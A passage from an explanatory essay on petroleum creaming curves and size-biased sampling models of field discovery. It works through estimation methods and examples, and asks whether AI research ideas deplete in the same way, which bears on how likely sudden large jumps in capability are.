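# Oil-field creaming curves as a model of depleting pools of large discoveries, and whether AI ideas fit it

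## What a creaming curve shows and why it is applied to AI

A creaming curve is a graph that petroleum companies use to judge how far they have exhausted an area. It plots the total volume of oil and gas found so far against exploration effort, usually measured by the number of exploration wells. The curve typically climbs steeply at first, because a few very large fields are found early, and then flattens as later finds get smaller. The name refers to skimming the cream off the top. Statisticians explain the shape by treating exploration as draws without replacement from a finite pool of fields, in which large fields are more likely to be drawn early.

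If the ideas behind progress in AI also form a finite pool, and researchers have already found the largest ones, then the remaining ones are small and a sudden large advance is unlikely. The strength of this argument depends on how the oil model works, how well it has forecast later discoveries, and how closely ideas resemble oil fields.

### From prospect to field

Petroleum forms in a source rock, migrates upwards, and collects where a trap holds it inside porous reservoir rock. Geologists look for places where this may have happened, often with seismic surveys, which record sound waves reflected by rock layers. They call a promising place a prospect, which Norsk Petroleum, an official Norwegian information site, defines as a possible trap whose volume of rock can be mapped and delimited.

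A company has to drill a prospect to learn whether it holds oil. An exploration well that tests a new prospect is called a wildcat. If it strikes oil, the company may drill appraisal wells to measure the find. Norwegian usage counts both types as exploration wells, but the number of wildcats better reflects the search for new fields, because appraisal wells are drilled where oil has already been found.

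Most wildcat wells fail. Norsk Petroleum describes the chance of success as the product of five probabilities: that the right geological setting exists, that there is a reservoir, that there is a trap, that petroleum migrated into it, and that the petroleum stayed there. Even if each probability is 80 per cent, the product is about one in three. That happens to match the recent world average success rate that *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) cites from the International Energy Agency, up from one in six about fifty years earlier.

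A field, or deposit, is a single accumulation of oil or gas, though in US Geological Survey (USGS) usage a field can also include several accumulations on the same geological structure. A play is a group of fields and untested prospects that share source rock, reservoir type and trapping history. Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, treats the deposits and prospects of one play as a finite population, to which sampling theory applies. Petroleum papers often call a single accumulation a "pool", but in statistics the word more naturally means the whole set from which someone draws. From here on, "pool" has only that wider meaning and refers to all the things waiting to be discovered, whether fields or ideas.

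### Reading the curve

Suppose a company drills ten wildcats in one play. The numbers are invented.

| Wildcat well | Find (million barrels) | Cumulative volume (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | dry | 400 |
| 4 | 250 | 650 |
| 5 | 90 | 740 |
| 6 | dry | 740 |
| 7 | 40 | 780 |
| 8 | 15 | 795 |
| 9 | dry | 795 |
| 10 | 5 | 800 |

The creaming curve plots the last column against the first. It jumps at the second and fourth wells and hardly rises after the seventh. The first five wells found 740 million barrels and the last five found 60. The company made three finds in each half, so the curve flattened only because the finds got smaller, from an average of about 247 million barrels to 20.

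Real curves tend to work the same way, if less neatly. The average volume a well adds is the success rate multiplied by the average size of a find. Sorrell and Speirs report that success rates in most regions decline gently or not at all, because better surveying makes up for the dwindling number of targets. They cite figures from the oil analyst Jean Laherrère showing that in the Middle East the success rate rose after 1972, from 24 to 33 per cent, while the average find shrank to a fifth of its earlier size. Each well therefore added only a little over a quarter of what it had before. Size has this much influence because field sizes are so uneven, with around 100 fields accounting for up to half of the world's oil production.

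Because the horizontal axis counts wells rather than years, a cut in exploration spending does not by itself flatten the curve. Palzor Shenga, in *The shrinking discovery curve*, an article for the consultancy Rystad Energy, notes that yearly discoveries averaged more than 20 billion barrels of oil equivalent in the early 2010s and have averaged slightly over 8 billion since 2020. But companies cut exploration spending over that period. A plot against years would flatten for that reason alone, even if each well still found as much as before.

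*Exploration Play Analysis from a Sequence Stratigraphic Perspective* (Snedden, Sarg and Ying, 2003) gives the Middle Jurassic play of the North Sea as an example of the textbook shape. Companies found giant fields such as Brent and Statfjord there in the 1970s, and the first eight years of exploration yielded about 77 per cent of the play's reserves. *Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential* (Cohn, Holzman and Cazier, 1988) looked at 13 provinces and found that discoveries in each followed roughly the same sequence, from large fields to significant but smaller ones to many small ones, whether the play lasted ten years or more than sixty.

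There are two ways to misread a flat line, and both bear on the AI question.

A plateau in a creaming curve can be mistaken for the end of large discoveries in a whole province when only one play has run down. Snedden and colleagues show that the curves for some long-explored areas have two or three plateaus, with a new climb between them. Companies tend to drill the obvious structures in shallow-water rocks first and reach the subtler deepwater reservoirs later. Sorrell and Speirs report that in the Paris basin, a curve through the data up to 1986 implied about 15 million tonnes of recoverable oil in total. A curve through the data up to 1996, after exploration had begun in a second region of the basin, implied 46 million. Colombia's large finds came in two periods, the 1920s and the 1980s, and *Hydrocarbon Discovery Potential in Colombian Basins* (2014) treats each as the start of a new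 creaming curve.

The other mistake is to read the curve as a forecast of the size of individual finds. In GEO EXPRO's *Serendipity maximisation*, the exploration consultant Ian Longley points out that a projection of 500 million barrels over the next ten years could equally mean one field of that size or many tiny ones. Ruling out a late large find, meaning a discovery far larger than recent ones after the curve has flattened, therefore also requires a model of which sizes remain.

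### How petroleum statisticians arrived at the model

According to Kaufman, the belief that larger deposits are found early is exploration folklore, as old as the industry. He credits J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts with the first model of it, in 1958. They studied the eastern flank of the Denver-Julesburg basin in Colorado, where, according to Sorrell and Speirs, companies had drilled 5,035 wildcats and found 338 fields, about one for every fifteen wells. Arps and Roberts sorted the fields into size classes. They assumed that the chance of finding another field of a given class depends on how many are left and on how much ground each covers. A field that covers more ground is easier to hit, even for someone drilling at random.

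In 1962 the geologist Zapp assumed that each further stretch of exploratory drilling in the United States would find as much oil as earlier ones had. He estimated a national total of 590 billion barrels, which Sorrell and Speirs call unrealistically large. In 1967 M. King Hubbert assumed that the yield would keep falling, and estimated about 170 billion for the 48 contiguous states. By 2007 the country had produced about 197 billion, though this includes oil from Alaska and the deepwater Gulf of Mexico. Assuming shrinking returns therefore gave a much better estimate, though probably still a somewhat low one.

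The comparison with AI centres on a model from the next decade. *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery* (Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt, 1975) was written when the highest public estimate of the recoverable oil still undiscovered in the United States was about 17 times the lowest. It dropped the size classes and proposed a simpler rule: within a play, the chance that a given field is the next discovery equals its share of all the volume still undiscovered. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling without replacement. Larger fields therefore come first on average, but a giant can still turn up late, with a probability that may be tiny or substantial depending on what is in the pool.

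The word "creaming" comes from J. Meisner and F. Demirmen, two Shell employees who in 1981 described the "creaming phenomenon", the declining return to exploration as an area matures. Snedden and colleagues are a bit generous in crediting them with formalising the plot. Sorrell and Speirs explain that the 1981 paper presented a forecasting method that used data on individual fields and simulated trends in success rates and field sizes, while the creaming curves in wide use today mostly come from fitting a line to regional totals by eye or by regression. People in the industry had drawn similar graphs long before 1981.

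### From oil to ideas

Economists have a looser version of this idea. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) traces it to Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, who explain slow economic growth by a "fishing out" or "low-hanging fruit" effect, in which good new ideas are becoming harder to find. Gordon's evidence is the growth of total factor productivity, roughly the part of economic growth that comes from using labour and capital better rather than using more of them. In the United States it grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by only 0.40 per cent a year between 2004 and 2014, with a partial recovery during the information technology boom in between. Holden Karnofsky discusses a similar hypothesis for art and science, "innovation as mining", in the Cold Takes essay *Where's Today's Beethoven?* In another, *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*,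 he explains that the metaphor affects how much credit innovators deserve, because they bring an idea forward in time but someone else would have had a chance to find something like it.

These phrases describe a decline but do little to explain it. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation from the economist Benjamin Jones, the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, each researcher needs longer to learn what others already know. That would slow discovery, and flatten a curve of ideas against effort, even if plenty of large ideas remained. The oil model is worth borrowing because it is more specific. It explains the decline by the removal of the large items, which implies that few of them are left.

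The argument is applied to AI because progress there comes partly from ideas, such as new training methods. An idea's size can be measured, for example, by how much it reduces the computation developers need to reach the same performance. If researchers draw these ideas from a pool, tend to find large ones early, and have searched hard for long enough that the large ones are mostly gone, then each remaining idea will add a little, and a single idea that transforms the field overnight is unlikely.

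If AI advances by small steps, developers and governments encounter each new level of capability soon after a slightly weaker one. They can test safeguards on the weaker system, see what goes wrong, and adjust. If one discovery produces a large jump, the first system with a dangerous ability may arrive before anyone has tested safeguards on a similar one, and its developer may gain a long lead over everyone else. The oil model measures progress by effort rather than time, so even if each idea is small, a large increase in research effort could produce many of them in a short time and make the change sudden.

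### What the analogy assumes

The comparison contains four separate claims, and each could be false while the other three are true.

The first claim is that the pool is finite. Nobody doubts this for oil, but a pool of ideas can be finite and still so large that decades of research barely touch it. Agrawal and colleagues note that the number of ways to combine pieces of existing knowledge doubles with each piece added, so ten pieces allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow over a billion. They assume that most of these are worthless. However, the argument against a late large advance holds only if the valuable combinations are also scarce relative to the searching that people have already done.

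Another claim is that the contents of the pool are fixed. Geology settled the size and position of every North Sea field long before anyone drilled there. Even in oil, this is only part of what matters, because better technology and higher prices can make an unwanted accumulation worth developing. The size of an AI idea may be much less stable. A method that achieves little on small computers might achieve a great deal on large ones, so researchers could pass over an idea that would later become large.

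The model also claims that larger items are found first. In oil, this happens because big fields cover more ground, which makes them easier to hit by chance, and because companies use geological indicators of size to drill the most promising prospects first, which is how Lillestol and Sinding-Larsen (2017) describe creaming. Neither cause guarantees this order. According to a simulation that Sorrell and Speirs cite, wells placed at random across the United States would have hit the enormous East Texas field by 1902 at the latest, but the industry found it in 1930. The pattern also applies within plays rather than across them, since companies often open up the easiest play first, not the richest. Ideas have no surface area, so the case for AI has to rest on something else, perhaps on researchers' ability to recognise a big idea in advance. If they lack that ability, the shrinking size of recent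 finds is weak evidence about the size of the ideas they have missed.

The remaining claim, that nothing replaces what people find, holds for oil but may well not hold for ideas. A new idea can add to the stock of possible ideas because other researchers can combine it with what they already know, as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues. If discoveries refill the pool quickly enough, and some of the additions are large, the curve can flatten for years and then steepen again.

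The oil model therefore has to come first, in a form exact enough to calculate with. The next sections cover methods for using a record of discoveries to estimate how much oil remains, and compare their forecasts with later finds, mainly on the Norwegian shelf. This groundwork is needed before assembling a similar record for AI training methods, testing the four claims against the evidence on ideas, and considering how probable a late large jump is.

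## The sampling model behind the curve

Arps and Roberts started with a company that drills at random. If a field covers an area A within a search area B, a random well hits it with probability A/B. Real companies do better than that, so Arps and Roberts multiplied the ratio by a constant C, the efficiency of exploration, which equals 1 for random drilling and 2 for drilling that is twice as good. A single well then misses the field with probability 1 − CA/B, and w wells in a row all miss it with that probability raised to the power w. Because CA/B is tiny, the result is very close to an exponential, which gives the Arps-Roberts formula for each size class:

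share of fields found after w wells = 1 − exp(−C × A × w / B)

Suppose the search area is 10,000 square miles, C is 2, and companies drill 1,000 wells. They should find about 86 per cent of the fields that cover ten square miles, but only 18 per cent of those that cover one. To find 86 per cent of the small ones, they would need 10,000 wells. Companies tend to find the large fields first here even if they cannot tell a large prospect from a small one.

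In practice geologists can often do better than random drilling. *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions* (Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues, 1980) estimated a separate exploration efficiency for each size class of field in the Denver basin, instead of a single constant for all of them. Exploration was about two to four times as efficient as random drilling for fields of 2 to 32 million barrels, and about as efficient as random drilling for smaller ones, so the larger fields were easier to find than their area alone would predict.

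Kaufman describes three drawbacks of the Arps-Roberts approach in his review. It needs the full history of dry holes as well as discoveries, someone has to choose the size classes, and it treats each class independently of the others. The 1975 model needs only the sizes of the discoveries, in the order companies made them.

### Two assumptions and a product

Kaufman and colleagues built that model on two assumptions about a single play:

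1. Nature draws the sizes of N fields independently from a parent distribution.
2. Exploration then draws from those N fields by size-biased sampling without replacement, each field's chance being its share of the undiscovered volume.

Uppuluri and Patil's *Sampling Proportional to Random Size* describes this as two stages of randomness. Whether the play contains a giant field depends on the parent distribution, and when explorers find it depends on the sampling rule. If a record shows no late large find, the play may never have had a giant, the giant may have been found early, or it may still be undiscovered.

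Neither assumption involves prices. Kaufman and colleagues argue that a price rise may make companies drill a play faster but does not change the order of discoveries within it. They admit that this does not hold for a mixture of plays, because high prices can draw companies towards risky plays with large fields.

The sampling rule gives the probability of any complete order of discovery. Pitman and Tran (2015), in *Size-biased permutation of a finite sequence with independent and identically distributed terms*, state it in general form. If x₁ is the size of the first find, x₂ the second, and so on up to N, then:

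P(order) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) × x₂/(x₂ + … + x_N) × … × x_N/x_N

Each denominator is the total volume left just before that discovery. Pitman and Tran note that statisticians use the same rule, which they call the Plackett-Luce model, to describe how voters rank candidates, and that biologists use it to describe the order in which new species appear in a sample.

Take a pool of five fields with sizes 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10, which add up to 200. The probability that companies find them in exactly that order is

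100/200 × 50/100 × 25/50 × 15/25 × 10/10 = 0.075

If size made no difference, each of the 120 possible orders would have a probability of about 0.008. Strict size order, largest to smallest, is nine times as likely as that, but it still happens in only about one play in thirteen. The reverse order has a probability of roughly one in 5,300.

The largest field is found first with probability 100/200, or 0.5. The probability that it is still unfound after two discoveries is the sum of the cases in which another field comes first and the second discovery is also not the largest. The 50 comes first with probability 0.25, which leaves 150 in the ground, and the second discovery is then a field other than the 100 with probability 50/150, so this case contributes 0.083. The cases that begin with the 25, the 15 and the 10 contribute 0.054, 0.034 and 0.024. The total is about 0.195, so in nearly one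 play in five the largest field is neither the first nor the second discovery.

The expected size of the first find is the average of the five field sizes, weighted by each field's chance of being found first: (100² + 50² + 25² + 15² + 10²)/200 = 67.25, compared with a plain mean of 40. Repeating the calculation for each later draw gives the expected size of that find.

| Discovery | Expected size | Expected cumulative volume | Chance that the largest field is still unfound |
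|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 120.8 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 158.9 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 184.0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 200.0 | 0 |

Petroleum statisticians call a plot of the expected sizes the discovery decline curve. The cumulative column is the creaming curve that the model predicts, with dry holes left out. It flattens smoothly because it is an average over all possible orders of discovery. A single play is one draw from those orders, so its curve can be much more ragged.

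Kaufman and colleagues simulated the same experiment with larger pools. They drew field sizes from a lognormal parent distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, with a median of about 0.4 million barrels and a mean of about 1.8 million. For each pool size, they averaged the results of 1,000 simulated plays. The first find averaged more than 12 times the parent mean with 100 fields in the pool, and more than 17 times with 1,200. With an unlimited pool, the ratio would be e³, or about 20. Expected sizes fell steeply after the first find, and in the pool of 100 only the first 20 finds had an expected size above the parent mean.

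The simulations also suggest that the expected size of a find depends on the ratio of found to unfound fields and hardly at all on the total number of fields. After 10 finds out of 100, a play is about as far down its decline curve as after 120 finds out of 1,200. The number of discoveries is therefore of little use for judging depletion without a rough idea of how many fields there were to begin with.

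Early discoveries are a badly biased sample of the pool, so fitting a curve to them as if they were typical gives the wrong parent distribution. In the simulations, the fields already found included too many giants compared with the parent, while the fields still in the ground included too few. The shortage of giants among the remaining fields grew as sampling went on. Fuller and Wang showed in 1993 that compact formulas can replace the long simulations previously needed for these calculations.

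To account for dry holes, Kaufman and colleagues also proposed that the chance of a well finding anything depends on how much undiscovered oil-bearing rock remains relative to the other undrilled prospects. If surveys give no help, drilling is like throwing darts into a volume of rock. This assumption makes the success rate fall, on average, as a play matures. They called it "descriptively harsh", because the success rate in some plays keeps rising for a while, and said that nobody had validated it. Given how gently success rates have declined in most regions, it looks like the weakest part of the model. The results about discovery sizes do not depend on it, because they count discoveries and ignore the dry holes between them.

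### How strongly size matters

The chance of discovery need not be exactly proportional to volume. Kaufman reports that Bloomfield and others suggested a generalisation in 1979 that raises each size to a power β, called the discoverability exponent, before computing the shares. At β = 0 every remaining field is equally likely to come next, and at β = 1 the rule is the original one. As β becomes very large, the order of discovery approaches strict size order, largest first.

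In the five-field pool, the field of size 100 is found first with probability 0.20 at β = 0, 0.34 at β = 0.5, 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.74 at β = 2. The probability that it is still unfound after two discoveries is 0.60, 0.38, 0.195 and 0.03 at the same values of β.

The Denver basin figures illustrate how the exponent arises. In the study by Drew and colleagues, fields in the largest size class held 64 times as much oil as those in the smallest, but covered only about 13 times the area. If area alone determined which fields companies found, the chance of discovery would rise with volume to the power of about 0.6. If exploration was also two to four times more efficient for the large fields, the exponent would be between 0.8 and 0.9. This calculation is rough because it uses only the largest and smallest size classes, and estimating β properly requires a full discovery record.

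The gain in efficiency depends on information, because companies cannot drill in order of true size without knowing the sizes. *Log-normal creaming and the likelihood of discovering additional giant petroleum fields* models drilling as sampling in proportion to expected size, estimated from geological indicators. β is high when the indicators are good enough for expected size to track true size. When they are poor, companies rank prospects largely by noise, and any remaining size bias has to come from the area of the target.

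### A clock for every field

The product formula is awkward for large pools because each probability depends on everything found before. Louis Gordon's *Successive Sampling in Large Finite Populations* (1983) links the order of selection to independent waiting times, which shortens most of the calculations.

Suppose each field has an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time. The clock of a field of size x has rate x^β, so the clocks of large fields tend to ring sooner. The chance that it has not rung by time t is exp(−x^β × t). The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. An exponential clock that has not rung yet behaves as if it had just been started, so after each ring, the chance that a given remaining clock rings next is its rate divided by the sum of the remaining rates. At β = 1, multiplying these chances for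 the fields in the order their clocks ring gives the product formula.

The variable t measures exploration effort and need not be proportional to years or wells. In the Arps-Roberts model it is proportional to wells, and the chance that a field is still unfound is exp(−C × A × w / B). This is the same expression with area as the rate and Cw/B as the time, so the two models are much more similar than they look. Kaufman's objection that Arps and Roberts ignore the interplay between size classes is also somewhat weaker, because the clocks are independent too at a fixed amount of effort. The interplay appears only when progress is measured in discoveries instead of effort, because each discovery then takes a place in the sequence that another field might have had.

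With the clocks in hand, one can ask how likely it is that exploration has missed something big. Suppose companies have found half of the fields of size s. Then exp(−s^β × t) = 1/2. A field k times larger has a rate that is k^β times higher, so the probability that it is still unfound is

(1/2)^(k^β)

We can call this the survival rule. For a field ten times larger, k^β is 10 at β = 1, and the probability that the field has been missed is 1/1024. At β = 0.5, k^β is about 3.16 and the probability is about 0.11. At β = 0, the probability stays at 0.5 because size doesn't affect the chance of discovery. The same record of medium-sized finds is therefore compatible with very different chances of a missed giant, depending on β.

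The rule also depends on how far exploration has gone. If companies have found only a tenth of the fields of size s, the 1/2 in the rule becomes 0.9. At β = 1, a field ten times larger then has a 0.35 probability of still being unfound. Steady finds of size s are not enough to tell whether the right starting figure is 0.9 or 0.5. An estimate of the pool therefore matters as much as an estimate of β, and anyone who applies the rule to AI methods will need both.

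### What depletion does to the tail

The survival rule is about a field that exists. To forecast a late large find, one also needs the number of such fields. Each field above some size L contributes its own probability of being unfound, so the expected number still in the ground is the sum of those probabilities. If the pool has N fields and the parent distribution has density f(x), the sum becomes

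N × ∫ f(x) × exp(−x^β × t) dx, with x running from L to infinity

The density f(x) represents the geology, and the exponential factor represents the history of exploration. They have opposing effects when the parent distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that fields become rare only slowly as size increases.

For example, let a pool contain 1,000 fields, with the expected number larger than x equal to 1,000/x. On average, 100 fields are then larger than 10, ten are larger than 100 and one is larger than 1,000. The tail is so heavy that the theoretical mean size is infinite. Suppose again that companies have found half of the fields of size 10.

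| β | Expected number unfound above size 100 (10 at the start) | Expected number unfound above size 1,000 (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.001 | effectively zero |

At β = 0 exploration has halved the number of fields of every size, so the tail keeps its original shape. At β = 1 the exponential factor has cut off the tail, largely regardless of how heavy it was, because an exponential in x eventually outweighs any power of x. At β = 0.5 the cutoff is more gradual and comes at larger sizes. The field above 1,000 has almost certainly been found, but there is a fair chance that at least one above 100 remains.

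Any positive β eventually cuts off this kind of tail, but if β is small, the cutoff can lie beyond any size that matters in practice. At β = 0.1, a field a thousand times larger than the half-found size still has a 0.25 probability of being unfound. An argument against late large finds therefore has to show that β is well above zero, not just positive.

The same mathematics explains the shape of the decline curve. For β = 1, Pitman and Tran show that a field discovered at time t has a size distribution proportional to x × f(x) × exp(−xt). The factor x raises the share of large fields among discoveries, and the exponential lowers it. When t is near zero, the exponential is close to 1, so early finds are far larger than average. As t grows, the exponential reduces the share of the largest fields first, and finds get smaller.

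The strength of the cut helps because nobody is sure about the shape of the parent distribution. Kaufman and colleagues compared the lognormal and gamma distributions on 21 groups of fields in Alberta. In 15 of them, the test accepted the lognormal and rejected the gamma at the 5 per cent level. But many of the samples were small, and the test was not very sensitive to the tail, which is the part that matters for giants. The Lloydminster play in Canada is a much better sample, with more than 2,500 deposits, and Kaufman reports that a lognormal fits it well except for the very largest and very smallest. This uncertainty about the extremes is tolerable when β is near 1 and the play is well explored, but when β is near 0 it directly affects the forecast.

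The survival rule also makes the less secure assumption that fields of the same size are equally likely to be discovered. Suppose that at β = 1 one large field in ten gives a misleading survey reading, so that companies find it only as fast as they would a field a tenth of its size. When they have found half of those smaller fields, the probability that a randomly chosen large field is still unfound rises from 1/1024 to 0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about one in twenty. Nearly all of that comes from the misread fields. The effect is stronger for a large field in a play that no company is exploring, because sampling has not begun there. The tiny probabilities that the rule gives for very large fields account only for bad luck in the draw. When they are that small, a giant field found late is more likely to be explained by a mistake about which fields were in the draw.

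### Shrinking finds from an unlimited pool

In the explanation so far, finds shrink because exploration removes the large fields. Meisner and Demirmen got the same pattern in their 1981 paper on creaming without removing any fields. As Kaufman describes their model, each discovery is drawn from an unlimited population of fields. The exponent β falls linearly as the number of wildcats increases, so a field's size strongly affects its chance of being drawn at first and matters less later. Kaufman points out that only this falling exponent makes the finds shrink.

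The lognormal distribution makes this model easy to work with because weighting it by x^β gives another lognormal. The variance of the logarithm stays the same, and the mean of the logarithm rises by β times that variance. If β falls linearly, so does the expected logarithm of the size of a find.

Kaufman and colleagues used a parent distribution with a variance of 3 in their simulations. With that distribution, the median find is about 8.1 million barrels when β is 1, 1.8 million when β has fallen to 0.5, and 0.4 million when it reaches 0. This twentyfold drop would bend the creaming curve, even though the proportion of large fields in the population has not changed.

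If the straight line is extended too far, β drops below zero, which would mean that companies find small fields in preference to large ones. Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen also assumed an unlimited population, but let the size bias decay exponentially as exploration matures, so that it fades without changing sign. *Creaming*, a Bayesian follow-up to their 2017 paper, reports that this version fits the available data well and applies it to the mature part of the Norwegian shelf. Their stated aim was useful prediction, and they did not offer the model as the best account of how companies explore. Treating it as a predictive tool seems right, since the number of real fields is finite.

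The two mechanisms imply different chances of finding more giants. In the example with a variance of 3, the chance that a find is a giant, meaning one over 100 million barrels, is about 7 per cent at β = 1 and 1 per cent at β = 0.5. At β = 0 it is about 0.07 per cent and stays there however many more fields companies find, so a thousand more finds would include 0.7 giants on average. In a finite pool with β = 1, the chance keeps falling towards zero.

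It is hard to tell from a discovery record which mechanism is at work. In the finite-pool formula with β = 1, each size x has the weight x × exp(−xt), where t is effort. Near any particular size, this weight behaves like a power of x with exponent 1 − xt, which falls linearly as t increases. At any one size, depletion therefore looks just like the fading bias of Meisner and Demirmen. But depletion makes the exponent fall faster for large fields than for small ones, whereas in their model it falls at the same speed for all sizes. Detecting this difference would require many large fields discovered late, which a mature play does not provide.

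An Australian case that Kaufman discusses has the same difficulty. Following Meisner and Demirmen, two geologists claimed in 1985 that the logarithm of field size falls linearly with discovery number in some of the country's basins. They checked the fit against simulated draws from a finite pool, in a test Kaufman found hard to follow. But either mechanism could produce a roughly straight line. In the simulations by Kaufman and colleagues, the expected size falls faster than exponentially at first and more slowly later, and that bend could easily be missed in a noisy record of a few dozen finds.

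A flattening creaming curve is evidence that finds are shrinking, but it cannot by itself show that the pool is finite or that the large items are gone. For oil, the evidence that the pool is finite comes from geology, because a play occupies a limited volume of rock that geologists can map.

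## Preparing a discovery record and estimating what remains

A geological map limits estimates of how much oil a play can hold, but it does not show how many fields there are or how large the undiscovered ones might be. Analysts estimate both from a discovery record, which lists finds in the order companies made them, with a size for each. Whoever compiles the record must decide which fields to include and how to measure them, and these decisions can change the estimates more than the choice of statistical method does.

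The underlying data are also poor. The United States has over 100,000 documented reservoirs and three million wells, and Kaufman found no single public database good enough for a national analysis. He quotes a 1991 National Academy review's complaint that assessors "commonly understate the inadequacy of their data, if they mention it at all."

### Where a play ends

The sampling rule applies within one play, so the analyst first has to draw the play's boundary. Kaufman reports that geologists broadly agree on the definition of a play but often disagree about particular cases. Most plays lie within a single rock formation, but in California and some Rocky Mountain basins one play can include several.

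A badly placed boundary can mix several plays in one record, and a β estimated from that mixture may be drastically wrong for each play. Kaufman cites 1983 work by Adelman and colleagues that showed this. For example, suppose one play has three fields of size 100 and another has three of size 10. The fields within each play are equal, so size cannot influence the order in which companies find them. If companies explore the rich play first, the merged record is 100, 100, 100, 10, 10, 10. An analyst who takes this for one play will conclude that companies find fields in strict size order and that β is enormous. If companies explore the poor play first, β will seem to be negative. Both estimates reflect only the order in which companies opened the plays.

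An inflated β is especially misleading when estimating whether a giant remains, because the survival rule then makes it look almost impossible that one was missed. Splitting the province into many narrow plays avoids this but leaves only a handful of finds in each.

### What counts as size

A field's size can mean its area, the volume of oil in place, or the recoverable volume. Arps and Roberts used area. Kaufman considers this natural in the Denver-Julesburg basin because most of its fields lie in lens-shaped traps that seismic surveys do not easily detect. Where surveys guide the drilling, another attribute may matter more. An analyst who wants a forecast in barrels can use volume and estimate from the record how strongly it affects discovery (β).

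A drawback of recoverable volume is that operators know it precisely only late in a field's life, and early estimates tend to be too low, as Sinding-Larsen, Lillestøl and Hood (2012) point out in *Distributions with Beta properties as a model for the parent size distribution*. According to a USGS review of 293 giant American oil fields, its list may lack older fields that have only recently grown into giants. Estimates for old fields have had decades longer to grow than those for new ones, so an uncorrected record exaggerates the decline in discovery size. Multiplying recent estimates by the growth that older fields showed from the same age corrects for this. If older fields typically doubled, a new find that its operator puts at 40 million barrels should enter the record as 80 million.

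Better technology can cause the opposite error by hiding the depletion of the best sites. Smith (2017), in *Estimating The Future Supply of Shale Oil*, applied the sampling model to the Bakken shale in North Dakota, where the oil lies in continuous beds instead of separate fields. He therefore treated drilling sites as the pool and measured the size of each site by its well's average daily output over the first 30 days. Average output rose from 856 barrels a day for wells begun in 2009 to 1,180 for those begun in 2014, but over the same years operators were learning to fracture the rock more effectively. Smith assumed that this learning raised output by 15 per cent a year and restated every well's output at 2008 efficiency. On that basis, the share of wells producing more than 400 barrels a day fell from 61 per cent to 25 per cent.

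### Order and effort

A creaming curve is better plotted against wells drilled than against years. The 1975 sampling model requires only the order of the finds, but an analyst needs the well count to use the Arps-Roberts formula or to forecast how much drilling the next finds will take.

Even a count of wells measures effort imperfectly, because a well drilled next to an old dry hole tests little new ground. Root and Schuenemeyer replaced the count with the share of the search area that wells had already ruled out. According to Kaufman, few people adopted this because it takes so much computation. In 1991 Rabinowitz added dry holes to the sampling model itself, with each one removing a fixed area from the ground still open to exploration.

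The analyst also has to decide where the record starts and stops. Smith ordered the wells by the date drilling began and left out everything before 2009. The model assumes that operators drill the best sites first, but in those early years they had little experience and probably could not tell good sites from bad. Including 2008 made essentially no difference. Smith also left out 2015, because 78 per cent of that year's wells had no output figures.

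Oil & Gas Journal's *Knowing Field Size Distributions Crucial in Estimating Profitability* recommends using only fields from the last 20 or 30 years, because companies tend to find many large ones early in a basin's history. That is sensible for judging the likely size of the next find, but it removes the early giants from the discovery record, and without them the sampling model can't measure the decline.

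### Finds that go unreported

Companies often do not report finds that are too small to be profitable. Schuenemeyer and Drew (1983), in *A procedure to estimate the parent population of the size of oil*, found that the number of small fields on record depends on the cost of exploration and development. Petroleum statisticians call this economic truncation. It could affect a large part of the record. Quirk and Ruthrauff, in *Analysis of Reserves Discovered in Petroleum Exploration*, estimate that about half of all discoveries in mature plays outside the Middle East are too small to be commercial, except onshore near existing infrastructure.

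The threshold also falls when the oil price rises. Finds that companies would once have ignored start to appear in the record, and the average reported find shrinks for reasons unrelated to depletion. The simplest protection is to choose a size above which reporting is close to complete and drop everything smaller. N is then the number of fields above that cutoff. This method can't estimate the small fields, but that matters fairly little if the question is whether a giant remains.

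### Finding the most likely pool

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the pool that would have been most likely to produce the observed record. Suppose a play has fields of size 100 and size 10, with three small fields for every large one. Companies find two large fields and then three small ones. If the pool began with two large and six small fields, the probability of that sequence is

200/260 × 100/160 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.48

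The last three factors are 1 because only small fields are left. If the pool began with four large and twelve small fields, the probability is

400/520 × 300/420 × 120/320 × 110/310 × 100/300 = 0.024

The pool of eight is therefore about twenty times as likely as the pool of sixteen. For a pool of 32 the probability is 0.012, and for an unlimited pool with the same proportions it is 0.007. So the record gives good grounds for preferring eight fields to sixteen, but very little for choosing between 32 and an infinite number. When companies have found only a small part of a pool, the record contains little information about its size, because their finds have hardly changed the pool.

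In practice the analyst doesn't know the proportions either. The usual method is to assume a lognormal parent distribution and estimate N together with the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of size. Smith explains that a record can determine all three because the general level of the sizes fixes the mean, the mix of large and small fixes the standard deviation, and the speed at which the large ones disappear fixes N.

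The best fit to 9,338 Bakken wells was a pool of 57,000 sites, a number Smith calls very uncertain. At 45,000 and 70,000 sites, the log-likelihood was only about two units below its peak. A common rule builds a 95 per cent interval from all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 units of the peak. With Smith's figures, that gives roughly 46,000 to 69,000 sites.

That range leaves out the largest source of doubt, which is the rate at which learning raises output. When Smith assumed 20 per cent a year instead of 15, the best estimate dropped to 37,500 sites, well outside the interval, and the remaining recoverable oil fell from 17.0 to 10.1 billion barrels. The rate has to come from outside evidence, because changing it changes the sizes in the record, and likelihoods for different data are not comparable. Smith based the 15 per cent on another economist's study of how operators chose their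 fracturing methods, which found gains of about 16 per cent a year.

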